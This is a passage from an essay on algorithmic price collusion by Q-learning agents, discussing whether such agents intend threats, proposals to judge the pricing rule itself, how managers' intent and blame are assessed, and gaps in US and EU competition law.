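In the two-price market, two agents can keep pricing high because they underestimate the value of the low price. At δ = 0.95, each values the high price at 0.3375/0.05 = 6.75, and every round confirms this estimate. If an agent's estimate for the low price is 6.50, it will not try that price once exploration has stopped, even though undercutting its passive rival forever would be worth 0.3679/0.05 = 7.36.

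The agent's estimate of 6.50 could reflect an expectation of retaliation that would never come. If so, by a definition based on beliefs, the agent would be pricing high to avoid a price war, even though its rival poses no threat. The retraining test would show no such intention, because the agent would abandon the high price even without a guarantee. Ward and colleagues' proof does not rule out this disagreement, since it covers only agents that always find the best policy.

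Intent and genuine collusion are therefore separate questions. An agent can act on a threat that does not exist, and a table of random numbers could happen to contain a response that deters a rival without any intention behind it. The estimate of 6.50 might be left over from rounds in which the rival priced at random, rather than reflecting an expected price war.

### Judging the rule instead of the mind

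Harrington proposes that the law judge the pricing rule itself, regardless of the agent's beliefs, and prohibit reward-punishment schemes. Investigators cannot read a manager's mind, but they can examine a program's code, or feed the program different price histories and record what it charges.

Normann and colleagues similarly argue that it doesn't matter how a strategy was found, as long as it contains a credible threat and a willingness to return to cooperation. Their argument applies whether a firm writes the rule by hand or its software learns it.

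*Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) also targets the rule. It argues that Q-learning agents that settle on a collusive outcome implicitly follow a simple penal code, with a normal path and a punishment path for each player that might deviate. It therefore recommends dismantling the punishments instead of acting on high prices directly. However, its empirical support is the 2020 experiment, and the later best-response calculations show that in most pairs of colluding agents, an agent could still profit by deviating.

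Harrington's approach has the advantage of using a criterion that investigators can test. But it would miss some harmful pricing, including the high prices without threats that Arunachaleswaran and colleagues studied. The law would also have to specify which deviations a pricing rule must deter, and by which rivals, because the same frozen policy can deter a single price cut but not a longer deviation, or deter one rival but not another.

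Den Boer and colleagues object to describing the software as an independent wrongdoer. They argue that collusive equilibria are implicit in Q-learning once a programmer has chosen the states, the prices and how exploration declines. In their view, all algorithmic collusion is pre-programmed, and "autonomous" describes how people perceive an algorithm rather than the algorithm itself. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso write that algorithms are "neither tempted nor deterred" and, following den Boer and colleagues, prefer to speak of optimality instead of threats.

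It is sensible to avoid words such as "tempted" when describing a frozen table, and we lose nothing important by asking instead whether its policy is a best response. But the claim that all algorithmic collusion is pre-programmed does not settle the question of intent, because an agent that passed every test of intention would also be doing what its program made it do. The same code can also produce different policies. In the two-price simulations, some pairs learned win-stay lose-shift and others learned always to price low. A court that knows the program caused a policy would therefore still need to determine whether the policy contains a threat.

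### The people who build and keep the software

Den Boer and colleagues accept that a developer's intentions may matter legally, but point out that a well-meaning programmer and a malicious one could write the same Q-learning program, so the code alone may not reveal what its author wanted. The settings could be more informative. Den Boer and colleagues see no obvious reason for two firms to choose price lists that lie mostly above the competitive price unless they already know the demand or intend to charge more.

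The developer and the seller are often different companies. Normann and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Calzolari and Hanspach that 27 percent of companies offering repricing software say their algorithms are self-learning.

In Harrington's opening example, two managers each adopt a learning program. Neither understands how it works or knows that the other has adopted one. Profits dip at first and then rise well above their old level, so both managers keep their programs.

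Each manager intends the higher profit under Ward and colleagues' definition, because any other program that guaranteed it would be just as good. Whether they intend the high prices depends on what they believe. A manager who knows that the profit comes from both firms charging more intends the high prices as a means to it, while one who credits the software with better demand forecasts does not. A manager who learns the real reason and keeps using the software could therefore come to intend the high prices, even though the software stays the same.

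Customers' losses are harder to classify. Ward and colleagues' definition covers direct intent, which excludes unwanted side effects. Indirect intent is broader and includes almost certain side effects, such as the deaths caused by someone who bombs a plane for the insurance money. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also show that the result can depend on how finely events are divided in the model. A manager who intends a high price also intends the customers' overpayment if the two are modeled as one event, but the overpayment can be a side effect if they are modeled separately.

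People can also be to blame for outcomes they did not intend. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner measure the blame for choosing one action over an alternative as

(probability of harm under the action − probability under the alternative) × (N − extra cost of the alternative)/N

The first factor is zero if the alternative is more likely to cause the harm, and the extra cost is zero if the alternative is cheaper. N must exceed the highest possible cost, and the larger N is, the less the extra cost reduces blame. Suppose a firm's software makes high prices 80 percent likely, replacing it would reduce this to 10 percent, the replacement costs 20 more, and N is 100. The first factor is 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70 and the second is (100 − 20) / 100 = 0.80, so the blame for keeping the software is 0.70 × 0.80 = 0.56, on a scale from 0 to 1.

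The probabilities can differ from those the manager believed. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a doctor who prescribes a drug without reading its warning, and they would judge the doctor by what the warning said. A firm that ignored good evidence about its pricing software could be blameworthy in the same way.

### What competition law requires

US and EU law prohibit agreements to restrict competition, not high prices as such. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, refers to contracts, combinations and conspiracies, which courts now understand as agreements. The US Supreme Court has described an agreement as a "meeting of minds", and EU courts have used phrases such as "joint intention". Harrington observes that all of these describe a mutual understanding among firms.

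US courts also ask how the firms reached that understanding. According to Harrington, successful cases have almost always included evidence that the firms communicated. The managers in his example never communicated, and he concludes that US law permits what their programs learned to do. Proof that both programs intended high prices would not by itself show that the firms had agreed.

EU law has a similar gap. Brambilla (2026) explains in *Algorithmic Tacit Collusion* that price fixing under Article 101 of the EU's founding treaty requires an agreement or a "concerted practice", a looser form of coordination between firms. People who use software to run a cartel meet this requirement, but agents can learn to keep prices high without any human involvement or contact between the firms.

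Den Boer and colleagues cite the US Justice Department's 2024 lawsuit against RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, and the settlement that RealPage announced in 2025. That case concerned competing landlords who used the same company's software, so it does not establish how a court would treat agents that learned separately.
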